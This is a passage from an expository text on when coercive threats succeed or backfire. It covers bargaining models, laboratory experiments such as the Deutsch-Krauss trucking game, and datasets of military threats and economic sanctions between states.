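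Sechser's model starts with a coercer who makes a single demand that the target can only accept or refuse. Refusal leads to a war in which the winner takes everything and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. Suppose the two sides are disputing land worth 100 to each. The coercer has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and the target would lose 10 from the fighting whatever the outcome. The target expects war to leave it with 70 − 10 = 60, so it will give up as much as 40 to avoid it. A coercer that knows this demands exactly 40, and the target accepts.

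With full information, threats in this model never fail, whether the coercer is strong or weak, but a stronger coercer demands more. Because the target can't make a counteroffer, the coercer also takes all the gains from avoiding war, which Nash's bargainers would share. If A could make B a final offer in the same way, it could demand 300 rather than 200.

Now suppose that only B knows how much damage the ads would do. A thinks that any amount between $0 and $500 is equally likely. It demands a payment of *x* dollars and binds itself to spend $100 on ads if B refuses. B pays if the damage would be at least *x*, which has a probability of 1 − *x*/500. On average, A can expect

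*x*(1 − *x*/500) − 100(*x*/500).

To find the best demand, consider raising it by one dollar. A gains that dollar if B still pays, and the chance of this is about (500 − *x*)/500. But there is a 1 in 500 chance that the extra dollar makes B refuse, in which case A loses the payment of *x* and spends $100 on ads. A should raise its demand until the expected gain and loss are equal:

(500 − *x*)/500 = (*x* + 100)/500, so *x* = 200.

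B pays $200 with a probability of 0.6, and A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80.

If running the ads costs A nothing, A loses only the payment *x* when B refuses. The condition becomes 500 − *x* = *x*, so A should demand $250. B accepts with probability 0.5, which gives A an expected gain of $125.

| A's demand | Chance that B pays | A's expected payoff if the ads cost $100 | A's expected payoff if the ads are free |
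|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 80% | 60 | 80 |
| $200 | 60% | **80** | 120 |
| $250 | 50% | 75 | **125** |
| $300 | 40% | 60 | 120 |

When carrying out a threat harms A less, A therefore demands more and is refused more often. Its failure rate rises from 40 to 50 per cent, but its expected payoff rises from 80 to 125. Someone who judged A only by how often its threats work would wrongly conclude that it had become worse at making them.

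The last row also applies to A's original demand that B leave, because leaving would cost B $300. When the ads cost $100, that demand would earn A only $60 on average, so A does better to ask for $200 and let B stay.

A's ignorance of the damage its ads would do costs both firms money. If A knew the damage, it could demand that much, up to the $300 at which B would rather leave, and collect $210 on average without running an ad. When A has to guess, B refuses in the cases where the ads would hurt it least. If A demands $200, it spends $100 on ads each time B refuses, and those ads do an average of $100 of damage.

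### Strong coercers and tough targets

In Sechser's model, the coercer doesn't know whether its target is tough and would suffer little from a war, or weak and would suffer more. In the dispute over land, suppose a war would do 10 worth of damage to a tough target, 30 to a weak one and 10 to the coercer. A tough target will give up at most 40, and a weak one at most 60. The coercer can demand 40 and be sure of getting it, or demand 60 and risk a war.

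If the target is tough with probability τ (tau), the larger demand brings the coercer

τ × (30 − 10) + (1 − τ) × 60 = 60 − 40τ

on average. This is more than 40 as long as τ is below one half. In general, the coercer takes the risk if τ is below

(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) / (coercer's cost + weak target's cost).

Suppose the coercer becomes more powerful. Its chance of winning rises to 40 per cent and its own cost of war falls to 5, while the cost rises to 15 for a tough target and 45 for a weak one. The safe demand is now 55 and the risky one 85, and the limit on τ rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the target has a 55 per cent chance of being tough, the weaker coercer would have demanded 40 and always got it, whereas the stronger one demands 85 and the target refuses 55 per cent of the time.

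Many writers have assumed that strength makes threats more successful because it frightens the target. Sechser agrees that it does frighten the target, but argues that it also emboldens the coercer to demand more. He considers the record of threats between states consistent with this.

The result depends on Sechser's assumption that war always harms a weak target by the same multiple of the harm it does to a tough one. The coercer doesn't know which type it faces, and the gap between them grows as the coercer becomes stronger. If A instead improved its ads so that they would certainly do between $300 and $500 of damage, it could demand $300 without any risk of refusal. Greater power leads to more failures only if it leaves the threatener uncertain enough to risk a larger demand. Sechser's appendix gives a condition under which the result still holds when the multiple changes.

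His model also implies that threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness. In the original dispute, a coercer that sees a 40 per cent chance that the target is tough demands 60, which only a weak target accepts, so the threat fails 40 per cent of the time. If the coercer thinks the chance is 60 per cent, it demands only 40, which both types accept. A target that gives in may therefore have seemed so tough that the coercer asked for very little, and observers can't tell from its surrender whether it is weak.

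A target has another reason to refuse when the two sides may meet again. Suppose a second dispute, over equally valuable land, is half as important as the first because it may never happen. A weak target that accepts a demand for 60 now reveals that it is weak and will face a demand for 60 next time. If it fights, the coercer will think it is tough and demand only 40. Fighting therefore reduces the later demand by 20, which counts as 10 now, so the weak target will concede no more than 50 in the first dispute. The coercer can tell the two types apart this way only if the second dispute matters less than the first. Sechser's proof omits this condition because of a sign error.

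The coercer's first demand falls from 60 to 50 because the target expects more demands to follow. If the coercer could credibly promise to stop there, the weak target would concede the full 60 at once. Sechser takes this as support for Schelling's view that threats need assurances.

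## When threats between people succeed or backfire

In Sechser's model, a target refuses when it would lose less by fighting than by giving in. In laboratory experiments, however, some people refuse even when they would lose less by giving in, and some pay to hurt whoever threatened them. A threat *backfires* when the threatener ends up worse off than if they had made no threat. For example, if B stays and A runs the ads, A ends with −100, whereas it would have had 0 without the threat.

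### The trucking game

The best-known experiment on threats in bargaining is a game that the social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published in 1960. *Resource Dilemma Games* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) explains that women played in pairs, each running an imaginary trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and starting with $4. A truck earned 60 cents when it reached its destination, minus one cent for every second of the trip.

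Each company had two routes. The short one ran along a one-lane road that the two trucks entered from opposite ends, and if they met, one had to back up. The long route had no other traffic but took so long that the company lost at least 10 cents on the trip.

According to Dean's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), the long route was 50 per cent longer than the short one. A loss of 10 cents on the long route means the trip took 70 seconds, so the short route should have taken about 47 seconds and earned about 13 cents when the road was clear. A truck that waited for the other to pass would still make a profit if it waited less than 13 seconds, and would do better than on the long route if it waited less than 23. Both players could therefore make money by taking turns to go first.

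Deutsch and Krauss varied which of the two players, Acme and Bolt, had a gate that could block the other's way through the one-lane road. In one condition neither player had a gate, in another only Acme had one, and in the third both did. The players sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. The experimenters told them to earn as much as they could for themselves and not to worry about the other player's profit. Each pair made 20 trips.

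| Who had a gate | Average joint result over 20 trips | Per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | About $2 gained | 10 cents gained |
| Acme only | About $4 lost | 20 cents lost |
| Both players | Nearly $9 lost | 44 cents lost |

Two players who took the long route on every trip would have lost about $4 between them. Pairs with one gate lost about as much. Pairs with two gates lost more than the $8 they had started with, so they would have been better off without the short road.

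When only Acme had a gate, Acme lost less than Bolt but still did worse than players in games where neither had one. More surprisingly, Bolt lost less when only Acme had a gate than when both did. Deutsch and Krauss concluded that a person facing someone who can threaten them may be better off without the means to threaten back.

They had expected something like this. According to Ramsey, they assumed that people in a conflict of interest who can threaten the other side will do so to make it yield, and that the other side will take this as hostility and resist harder or threaten back. The losses fit both assumptions, but the totals alone can't show that hostility caused them.

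In a second experiment, published in 1962, Deutsch and Krauss gave the players headphones and let them speak to each other if they wished, but this made no significant difference to their earnings. Many players found it hard to start a conversation with a stranger and said little. In a third experiment, players had to say something on every trip. Pairs with one gate then did almost as well as pairs without gates, but pairs with two gates barely improved. *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same ranking and adds that only players without gates could get the most out of the game.

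What people said, and when, mattered more than whether they could speak. In a 1966 follow-up by Krauss and Deutsch, pairs bargained more successfully when the experimenters had taught them to propose fair terms, and talking after a deadlock worked better than talking before it.

### Is a closed gate a threat?

Shutting a gate does not by itself state a demand or a condition, so under the definition used here it is a penalty, or at best the first move in an unspoken compellent threat. Players in the first experiment could not communicate in words. Deutsch and Krauss defined a threat as the communication of an intention to harm another's interests, but they varied who had the means to do harm. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of arming bargainers than about the effects of saying "do this, or else".

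A threat made before the penalty may even help, because the players need to coordinate as well as compete. The psychologist Philip Gallo pointed out that a player without a gate has only three real choices: go, wait, or take the long route. *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game* (Mack, 1969) built on this analysis and replaced the trucks with two manufacturers sending goods by rail. In the table, the first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

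| | Second player goes | Second player waits | Second player uses the slow train |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player goes** | Blocked | 20, 15 | 20, 10 |
| **First player waits** | 15, 20 | Blocked | 15, 10 |
| **First player uses the slow train** | 10, 20 | 10, 15 | 10, 10 |

After each blockage the players choose again, with every payoff 5 lower. If they block each other six times, each loses 25.

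Suppose both players try to go first and the second player gives way at the next attempt. The first player then gets 15, the same as if they had waited at the start, and the second player gets 10. The winner therefore gains nothing from a standoff over one delivery. A standoff can benefit the winner only if it teaches the other player to give way on later deliveries, and both players can hold out for that reason.

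In a game like this, a player who announces "I'm going now, and I'll shut the gate if you enter" at least settles who goes first. If the other player waits, the gate stays open, and the two can swap places next time. In 1966, R. W. Shomer, A. H. Davis and H. H. Kelley found that threats in the trucking game could serve as signals that helped the players coordinate. Many players also learned to deal with the gates over time and improved their earnings, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

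Other critics questioned whether the gates had caused the losses. Mack reports that Borah repeated the experiment in 1963 and attributed the losses to the length of the long route and differences between the conditions. In a second experiment, Borah gave players the power to deliver an electric shock. The outcome of the bargaining did not differ significantly whether players understood the shock as a means of coercion, a warning of worse to come, or nothing in particular.

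Deutsch and Krauss's players lost only imaginary dollars, and people with nothing at stake may enjoy blocking a rival more than driving a truck. Gallo tested this in 1966 by letting some pairs play for substantial real sums. These pairs cooperated far more than pairs who played for imaginary money. This suggests that the use of imaginary money contributed a good deal to the size of the losses in 1960, though it doesn't show that gates are harmless.

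Froman and Cohen's 1969 study also supports the original finding. They tried to avoid the problems critics had identified in the trucking game by using a different kind of bargaining game, and still found that having threats available made bargaining less efficient. Together, these studies make it likely that giving people the means to hurt each other often reduces their joint earnings. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and it probably shrinks when the stakes are real, when players have time to learn, or when they can signal before doing any harm.

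### A gain for one side and a loss for both together

A threatener is usually trying to get a larger share of the pair's total, so the total alone is an odd measure of the threatener's success. The experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which targets could share a sum of money or grab most of it, can be used to examine both the total and the threatener's share.

The payoffs in their shorter game, combined with the rates at which players shared and punished, give a rough idea of what a threat was worth:

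| Message | Threatener's average | Target's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | $9.16 | $7.91 | $17.07 |
| Another message | $7.31 | $10.75 | $18.06 |

On these figures, the threatener gained nearly $2 by threatening and the target lost nearly $3. The difference is money that punishment destroyed. Because players chose their own messages, the comparison also reflects differences between people who threaten and people who don't. Even so, a threat can succeed for the person who makes it and still count as a failure when success is measured by both players' combined earnings.

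Acme's gate had no such benefit. One likely reason is that a target in Dufwenberg's game could see exactly how to comply and could do so in one move, whereas a player in the trucking game who gave way on one trip still had to settle the next.

### Threats and anger

A negotiator who wants to apply pressure can threaten a penalty or get angry. Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues (2011), in *Hot or cold*, compared the two in three experiments. Participants negotiated by computer and received angry or threatening messages from a counterpart that was in fact simulated, so the researchers could treat everyone in a group the same way and measure how much each participant conceded.

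The first experiment compared anger with a control message. Anger affected concessions, and a statistical analysis suggested that this was largely because participants took it as a sign of a threat. The second experiment compared anger with an actual threat, and the threat won larger concessions. The explanation was *poise*, meaning that participants saw the threatener as confident and in control of their own feelings and decisions. In the third experiment, participants still conceded more to a threat than to anger, even though they had an attractive alternative if the negotiation failed.

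These results are compatible with the idea that anger makes a threat believable. A hot temper may convince B that A will punish a refusal, but an angry message leaves B to work out what A wants, what A will do, and whether A will calm down once it gets its way. "Leave by 1 March or I'll run the ads" states both the demand and the punishment. If A says it calmly, B may also suppose that A has already considered the harm to itself and decided to accept it.

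The psychologist Margaret Neale, who worked on the experiments, summed up the finding in Krakovsky (2012): "anger isn't as effective as a simple threat in getting people to concede." The second and third experiments compared threats only with anger, so they don't show whether a threat would work better than patience or a good offer. The simulated counterpart also had no future dealings with the participant and no money for the participant to destroy. The experiments therefore measured what a threat can extract when most of the ways it can backfire are removed.

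### How openly, and how early

In *Not All Threats are Created Equal*, Sinaceur and Neale (2005) studied how a threat's implicitness and timing affect how well it works. A could explicitly tell B "leave, or we'll run ads against you", or it could imply the threat by mentioning that it has been talking to an advertising agency. It could do either at the first meeting or after weeks of argument.

The theory of credibility implies a trade-off between implicit and explicit threats. An implicit threat lets B leave without appearing to obey an order, and it lets A drop the matter without going back on its word. Because A can back down this way, B may not believe the threat. B may also miss it altogether. An explicit threat makes it clearer what B has to do, but it puts A's reputation at stake.

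The timing of a threat matters because each side learns about the other as they bargain. At the start, A hasn't learned how much staying is worth to B, so A is more likely to demand too much. B may also take an early threat as proof that A never meant to bargain. After a deadlock, both sides have a better idea of what the other will accept, and B has seen A try other things first. Krauss and Deutsch found that talking helps more after a deadlock, which is consistent with this, although their players were proposing terms, not threatening each other.

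The best moment for a threat may also depend on the target's mood. *When is the best time to threaten someone*, a blog post, quotes a study of bill collectors that covered 5,561 verbal exchanges in 192 telephone calls. Threats worked best when the debtor was unresponsive but not hostile. When the debtor was upset, encouragement worked better. This study is one of the few sources of evidence from real negotiations with money at stake. However, collectors decide whom to threaten as they go. If an experienced collector saves threats for debtors who sound able to pay, the threats will seem more effective than they are.

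### Why threats backfire

**Retaliation in kind.** The most obvious danger is that the target hits back. Suppose B can also buy ads, which would cost B $100 and do A $500 of damage. If every refusal ended in both campaigns, A would finish each one with −600. Making the threat when B refuses with probability *r* would then be worth

300 × (1 − *r*) − 600 × *r* = 300 − 900*r*.

A should make the threat only if *r* is below one in three. Without retaliation, the limit would be three in four. Retaliating costs B another $100 and wins nothing back, so B wouldn't do it if it cared only about money. But B may care about something else as well, and so might retaliate anyway.

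Mack reports that in computer-based bargaining experiments by Meeker, Shure and Moore in 1964, pairs in which both players used threats earned significantly less than pairs in which at least one held back. But the pairs in which someone held back tended to include people who had been more cooperative before the game began. Such people might have earned more anyway, so the experiments don't establish that mutual threats caused the lower earnings.

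The same researchers also found that players who responded to threats quickly and consistently could contain a belligerent opponent, while those who hesitated and wavered made escalation more likely. This doesn't fit the usual warning against answering a threat with a threat, and it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that Bolt was better off without a gate. Perhaps having a weapon is harmful on average because most people use it badly.

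The damage from threats depends on how much harm each side can do. In a 1965 study, Harvey Hornstein found that bargaining was more profitable when the possible harm was smaller and when one player could do more harm than the other. Players with large resources threatened weak opponents more often, and threats became less common as the players approached equality. Equality can therefore make threats rarer but bargaining less profitable, presumably because the threats that do occur lead to longer fights.

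Some people refuse to comply with threats because they dislike being told what to do. Psychologists call this *reactance*, a term from Jack Brehm's work in the 1960s. Deutsch and Krauss explained their results similarly. Dean gives the example of a neighbour who asks you to water the plants during a holiday. Most people would agree, and would look kind for doing so. But if the neighbour threatens to leave the television on full blast all week otherwise, agreeing to the same small favour means submitting to the threat.

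The trucking game is weak evidence for this idea, although the example is persuasive. A player who shut a gate may have resented the other's gate, wanted to win, or simply not seen how to take turns. Some results also suggest that resistance to threats is far from automatic. Svenn Lindskold and James Tedeschi found in 1971 that children with high self-esteem complied more with threats than other children did, and earned more rewards. One might expect the opposite if threats provoked people mainly by wounding their pride. In the third experiment by Sinaceur and colleagues, even participants who could walk away without losing much conceded more in response to a threat than to an angry message.

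Deutsch later accepted that threats don't have to lead to conflict. In a 1973 book he suggested that the players in his early experiments had seen the threats as illegitimate claims. People may accept a threat more readily if they think the threatener has a right to make the demand or has a greater need. This would explain why a landlord can threaten to evict a tenant over unpaid rent without starting a feud, but would start one by demanding a share of the tenant's wages.

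A threat can succeed and still damage the relationship and later dealings. Terry Nardin (1968) found that when a sender made threats but could have used a more cooperative approach, the people threatened concluded that the sender was hostile. Ramsey says they did so whatever else they knew about the sender. *The Norm of Equity as a Factor* (Michelini, 1973) reviewed experiments in which threats led to disagreement, attempts to influence the threatener in return, and withdrawal from contact. But in Michelini's own research, the type of message had no effect on how people divided money. If threats harm relationships more than they change the immediate division, an experiment that ends once the money is divided will miss much of that harm.

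Threats are also most useful between people who have little friendship to damage. Tornatzky and Geiwitz, in *The effects of threat and attraction*, found that threats helped pairs who didn't much like each other but did not help pairs who did. Perhaps friends could already cooperate, while strangers or people who disliked each other needed a way to enforce a bargain.

**Loss of face.** People also fight back to avoid looking weak. Bert Brown found in a 1968 experiment that bargainers who had lost face before an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate against a threat. Of the four explanations for backfire, this one has the most direct experimental support, because Brown studied the need to save face itself. His finding also supports Schelling's suggestion that threateners might sometimes do better to make their demands in private.

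The power to punish doesn't necessarily overcome these problems. In a 1967 experiment by Peter Gumpert, bargainers who could punish as well as threaten made more threats and were more likely to be believed, but they also became more competitive and were less successful at reaching good outcomes. The theory of credible threats predicts the more frequent and more believable threats, but the increased competition and worse outcomes are a reason to doubt that credibility is all a threatener needs.

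### Advice for negotiators

Practical guides generally recommend using threats sparingly. In one of the better-known guides, published in 2004, Adam Galinsky and Katie Liljenquist argued that threats can be necessary when talks reach a heated deadlock, and that negotiators do better to combine threats with promises than to rely on promises alone. In their view, promises without threats invite exploitation, while the prospect of punishment motivates cooperation.

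The advice about deadlock agrees with the little evidence there is on timing, nearly all of it indirect. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Threats in Negotiation* likewise treats a threat as something to try after attempts at collaboration have failed. Trying collaboration first also spares A the risks of a threat if B would have accepted a reasonable offer.

The claim that punishment motivates cooperation has better support. Dufwenberg's players shared more often after a threat, and the pairs of strangers in Tornatzky and Geiwitz's experiment bargained better when they could make threats. But as the trucking game shows, two people who can punish each other may spend their time doing so, particularly if neither has said clearly what the other must do to make it stop.

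Galinsky and Liljenquist mention research in which people judged counterparts more favourably for using both threats and promises than for using promises alone. That is compatible with Nardin's result, since someone who threatens but also offers something has not chosen threats *instead of* cooperation. Unlike politeness, a promise also gives the target some of the assurance that a bare threat lacks, because the target learns what it will get by complying.

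Guides also warn negotiators not to make threats they won't carry out. Laboratory evidence is a poor test of this advice. Targets in Dufwenberg's experiment believed threats more than they should have, which might encourage a bluffer, but the players kept changing partners, so nobody had to face the same target after a failed bluff. The harm from bluffing is easier to see in longer relationships. The Harvard Program on Negotiation describes how other governments learned to ignore threats by the United States, or to answer them with hollow promises, after it repeatedly failed to carry them out. The Trump administration threatened Mexico with new tariffs after it had already renegotiated a trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. The journalist Neil Irwin took the message to be that "No deal is ever a done deal". A target that believes this has less reason to give in, even if it is sure that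 refusing will bring tariffs.

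## When threats between states succeed or backfire

Researchers can't assign threats to governments at random, as they can to players in a laboratory, so they collect past threats and count how many worked. The result depends heavily on which threats they include and how they define success.

### Two hundred and ten military threats

Sechser's dataset of compellent threats covers 1918 to 2001. A case counts only if a state explicitly demands a material change and indicates, in words or by public manoeuvres, that it will use force if the target refuses. Sechser leaves out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He also leaves out cases in which a state seizes something and then warns the previous owner to drop its claim, because complying must require the target to act.

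Each target of a threat counts as a separate case, so the Soviet Union's threat against Britain and France over Suez in 1956 counts as two. Japan's long list of demands on China in 1936 counts as one because a single threat backed all of them. The data include bluffs and demands that the threatener hoped the target would reject. Sechser reasons that such insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight.

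A threat succeeds if the target voluntarily meets the main substance of the demands. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats (41 per cent) succeeded.

| Who made the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A state with higher military spending than its target | 163 | 36% |
| A state with lower military spending | 47 | 60% |
| A nuclear state, against a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18% |
| A state without that advantage | 177 | 46% |
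| A state that mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50% |
| A state that did not | 48 | 13% |

Weaker states therefore had the better record. (One sentence in Sechser's later chapter on bargaining mistakenly reverses this result.) The nuclear figures are less reliable because they rest on only six successes, and only one of those, the Soviet threat against France in 1956, plausibly invoked nuclear weapons. The comparison group also includes every threat made before 1945, when no state had nuclear weapons.

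*Standoffs*, a book chapter on more than 200 compellent threats, reaches the milder conclusion that nuclear states succeed no more often than other states, even when they have nuclear superiority. Downes and Glaser put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent. None of these results suggests that a nuclear arsenal makes a demand likely to succeed.

The figures for displays of force fit the theory of costly signals better. But states presumably mobilise more often when they are serious, so the display itself may not have produced the whole difference. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a target that gave in at once left the threatener little reason to mobilise, which should have improved the record of threats without a display.

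### Why strong states fail

In the bargaining model described earlier, a powerful state's threats fail more often because it can risk making larger demands. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) gives a different explanation. A target may resist because giving in would show others that it yields to threats. Suppose B would lose $300 by leaving the market and expects to lose another $250 because firms that see it leave will make their own demands. Leaving would cost B $550, more than the $500 of damage from the ads, so B stays.

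A could still get B to accept, despite B's concern for its reputation, by offering B $60 along with the demand or by demanding less. The threat fails if A doesn't know about the 250 and thinks its threat is more than strong enough. Sechser argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely, because it contributes to information problems that lead challengers to underestimate how much giving in would hurt their targets' reputations. A strong threatener's assurance problem adds to that harm.

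Sechser's example is again the Finnish crisis of 1939. On this explanation, Stalin needed to offer Finland enough to compensate for both the islands and the risk of further demands. In practice, a state that gambles, as in Sechser's other account, may be right to take the risk even if it loses, whereas a state that misjudges its target's reputation costs would have done better with more information.

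Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain offers a rival explanation in *Cheap Threats* (2016). The United States has made war less burdensome for itself by using volunteers, contractors, drones and precise air power, and by borrowing to pay for it. If threatening and fighting a war both require little sacrifice, a country that hardly cares about the dispute may do both. The target therefore learns nothing about how long the United States will persist. Chamberlain found that American compellent threats succeeded 55 per cent of the time in the Cold War and 25 per cent of the time afterwards.

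Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that these rates come from only 19 cases, 11 of them from the Cold War. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953 the American secretary of state supposedly sent China a nuclear ultimatum through the Indian prime minister, who denied passing it on.
- In 1970 Syrian tanks withdrew from Jordan after mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance, while the American ships offshore were there mainly to deter the Soviet Union.
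- In 1972 the United States bombed North Vietnam, which then signed terms almost identical to those it had accepted three months earlier.

Without these three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent, and the decline that Chamberlain tries to explain almost disappears. Sechser admits that the cases are ambiguous, and he is defending a competing theory. But if three debatable judgements can halve the success rate, the sample is too small to support much of an argument.

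He also objects on logical grounds that if force were really cheap for the United States, its opponents would have no reason to doubt its threats to use it. He thinks they doubt them because a long ground war is still expensive. When Barack Obama announced in 2011 that he would not send ground troops to Libya, he told Muammar Gaddafi how far the United States would go.

Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015) looks at what the threatening state demands. The United States has often told weak states to change their governments or give up valuable parts of their homeland. A ruler told to give up power may have little to gain by complying, however credible the threat is.

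### Economic sanctions, threatened and imposed

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a much larger set of 1,412 cases. A sanction here is any limit on economic relations that a government uses to change another government's policy, including tariffs, export bans, frozen assets and cuts in aid. A tariff that only protects domestic producers doesn't count. A case can begin with a threat or with a sanction imposed without warning. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. Nearly half of all the cases are purely trade disputes.

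The success rate depends on whether compromises count as successes and on how one treats the 388 cases that were still ongoing or whose outcome the researchers couldn't determine.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
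| Coders judge that the sender achieved more of its goals than the target | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The highest figure in the table is twice the lowest. None is comparable with Sechser's 41 per cent, because he counts partial compliance as a failure.

Of the 576 successes on the broader definition, 262 came before the sender had imposed anything. That is 46 per cent of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat. The other 314 are 37 per cent of the cases in which senders imposed sanctions. Threats seem to have done better, but the comparison is biased in their favour, because when a target defies a threat and the sender carries it out, the case is counted under imposed sanctions and not as a failed threat.

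A fairer rate would divide the 262 early successes by all the threats that senders made, including those they later carried out. If every imposed sanction had followed a threat, the rate would be 262 out of 1,412, or 19 per cent. The true rate is between 19 and 46 per cent, depending on how many senders imposed sanctions without warning. These totals don't show that a threat is more likely to work than a sanction, but a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss almost half the successes.

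Those missing successes also probably involve the targets most willing to give in. Suppose A threatens one rival in each of 100 towns with ads that would cost the rival $500. Sixty would lose less than that by leaving, and 40 would lose more. Ten of the 60 don't believe A, so 50 rivals leave at once and 50 stay. A then runs ads against those who stayed. The ten doubters leave once they see they were wrong, but the other 40 stay because they had already decided that the market was worth the damage.

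The threat made 50 of the 100 firms leave, and the ads made ten of the remaining 50 leave. The ads look much less effective, although each rival faced the same damage. These results don't show that A should threaten without ever advertising, since the first 50 left only because they expected the ads. If A stopped running them, rivals in the next 100 towns would notice.

According to Morgan and colleagues, early research on sanctions focused on single famous cases, which were famous because they had dragged on without success, and concluded that sanctions don't work. In their own data, half the cases with a known end date finished within a year.

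Military data can miss easy successes in the same way. Sechser warns that the two most widely used datasets of international disputes leave out encounters that never led to military action or a serious danger of war, so they may omit threats that the target obeyed immediately. His own dataset includes such threats if they came with a stated demand. But a small country may give a powerful neighbour what it wants after a polite request, and no dataset of explicit threats will record that. Powerful states may therefore have a poor record partly because they only need to threaten their most stubborn opponents.

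Sanctions also work more often when several countries take part. On the strict definition, groups of senders succeeded in 51 per cent of cases with known outcomes, and single senders in 31 per cent. A group can close off more of the target's trade. Governments may also prefer to join efforts that already look likely to succeed, so adding partners to a hopeless demand might not help.

### Do voters punish empty threats?

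In Sechser's data, threats by democracies succeeded 40 per cent of the time and threats by other states 42 per cent. If audience costs make public threats believable, democracies should have had the higher rate, because their leaders depend on voters.

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Sechser found that the evidence for a democratic advantage was "surprisingly weak". Earlier studies had relied on datasets that contained few threats of any kind, let alone successful democratic ones, and did not properly measure whether a threat had worked.

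In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats that would clearly commit them, because they wanted to keep their options open. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. People who worried about national honour did so whether or not anyone had made a threat. Threatened authoritarian governments didn't seem to reason about democratic voters as the theory predicts.

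Defenders of the theory can answer part of this criticism. If backing down did leaders serious political harm, they would avoid being caught doing it, and historians would find few whom voters had punished. But the theory also depends on the target noticing that the leader cannot easily back down. Snyder and Borghard's evidence about authoritarian governments is harder to explain away.

Because real cases are scarce, some researchers use survey experiments with hypothetical ones. In a 2007 study by Michael Tomz, Americans read about a president who either stayed out of a foreign conflict or threatened to intervene and then stayed out. They disapproved more of the president who had made the threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz later found, in 2012, that a president could reduce this disapproval by explaining that new information had made backing down the right decision.

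Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) noticed that one of Tomz's two presidents, unlike the other, both broke his word and threatened war, which some people dislike in itself. After separating the two reactions, they concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. A leader whose supporters oppose war might lose approval by making the threat and regain some by dropping it, so their disapproval would do nothing to convince the target that the leader will carry it out.

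The experiments are strong evidence that some people disapprove of empty threats. But that disapproval seems too small, too easy for leaders to explain away, and too poorly understood by foreign governments to give democracies the bargaining advantage that the theory predicted.

### Provocation

Public opinion in the threatened country may matter more. In *Coercion and Provocation* (2021), Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang examine cases in which threats or violence seem to increase the target's determination to resist. They call this effect *provocation*.

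A threat can provoke its target and still succeed. Suppose A threatens to run ads that would do B $500 of damage unless B leaves. Leaving would have cost B $300, but the threat offends B's owner so much that it now costs the equivalent of $450. B still leaves, because the ads would cost it more. If the insult had raised the cost of leaving to $600, B would have stayed, and A would have been better off saying nothing. A count of refusals therefore misses the targets that were provoked but gave in anyway.

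Dafoe and his colleagues base their theory on reputation and honour. A target's concern for its reputation should weaken if nobody else will hear about the threat, but honour can still matter because the target may regard submission as shameful in itself. Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them* explains that an act is more provocative when the target country believes its honour is being challenged.

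Other researchers put more weight on anger. Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, cite work in political psychology in which public statements and mobilisations arouse emotions among the target's leaders and citizens. Anger might fade if the threatener waits, and might also make the target willing to accept losses just to hurt the threatener. A concern for reputation alone would not explain either effect.

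A target can also become harder to move for reasons that have nothing to do with being provoked. Dafoe and colleagues consider several:

- Observers may have underestimated how determined the target was all along.
- The threat may have revealed something about the threatener's character or strength.
- A target that has already suffered losses may not want them to have been for nothing.

The researchers used survey experiments to separate these possibilities. If one group reads about a country that attacks and another about a country that doesn't, the first group will probably imagine a country that is more hostile in other ways too. A *hypothetical natural experiment* reduces this problem by telling readers that chance decided whether the attack happened. The researchers also used a placebo treatment and tested whether beliefs about other matters could explain the effect. They concluded that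 provocation is real and that their design made the alternative explanations unlikely. But survey respondents don't face the consequences of their choices, so the experiments are better evidence that provocation exists than of how often it changes a government's decision.

After a public threat, the target's leaders may be unable to give in even if they want to. *Tying The Adversary's Hands* (2018), a dissertation, looks for this effect in real crises, including the 1962 war between China and India and the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union.

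In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied Chinese public opinion and argue that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act toughly. This resembles an audience cost, but it falls on the side that received the threat, and in a country without competitive elections.

Provoking the target can sometimes help a threatener. In the model by Cho and colleagues, a signal can be more believable because it hardens the target, much as a private threat is informative in Trager's account because of its dangers. But the target is then more determined, so the threatener may still be no closer to getting its way.

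### Telling a provoked refusal from a refusal that was coming anyway

If B refuses A's demand, we need to know what B would have accepted before the threat to tell whether the threat provoked it. If B had been willing to sell for $300 and now wants $450, though its business is worth no more, the threat may have made B more stubborn. If B had already turned down $700, it was never going to leave to avoid $500 of damage, and A chose the wrong target.

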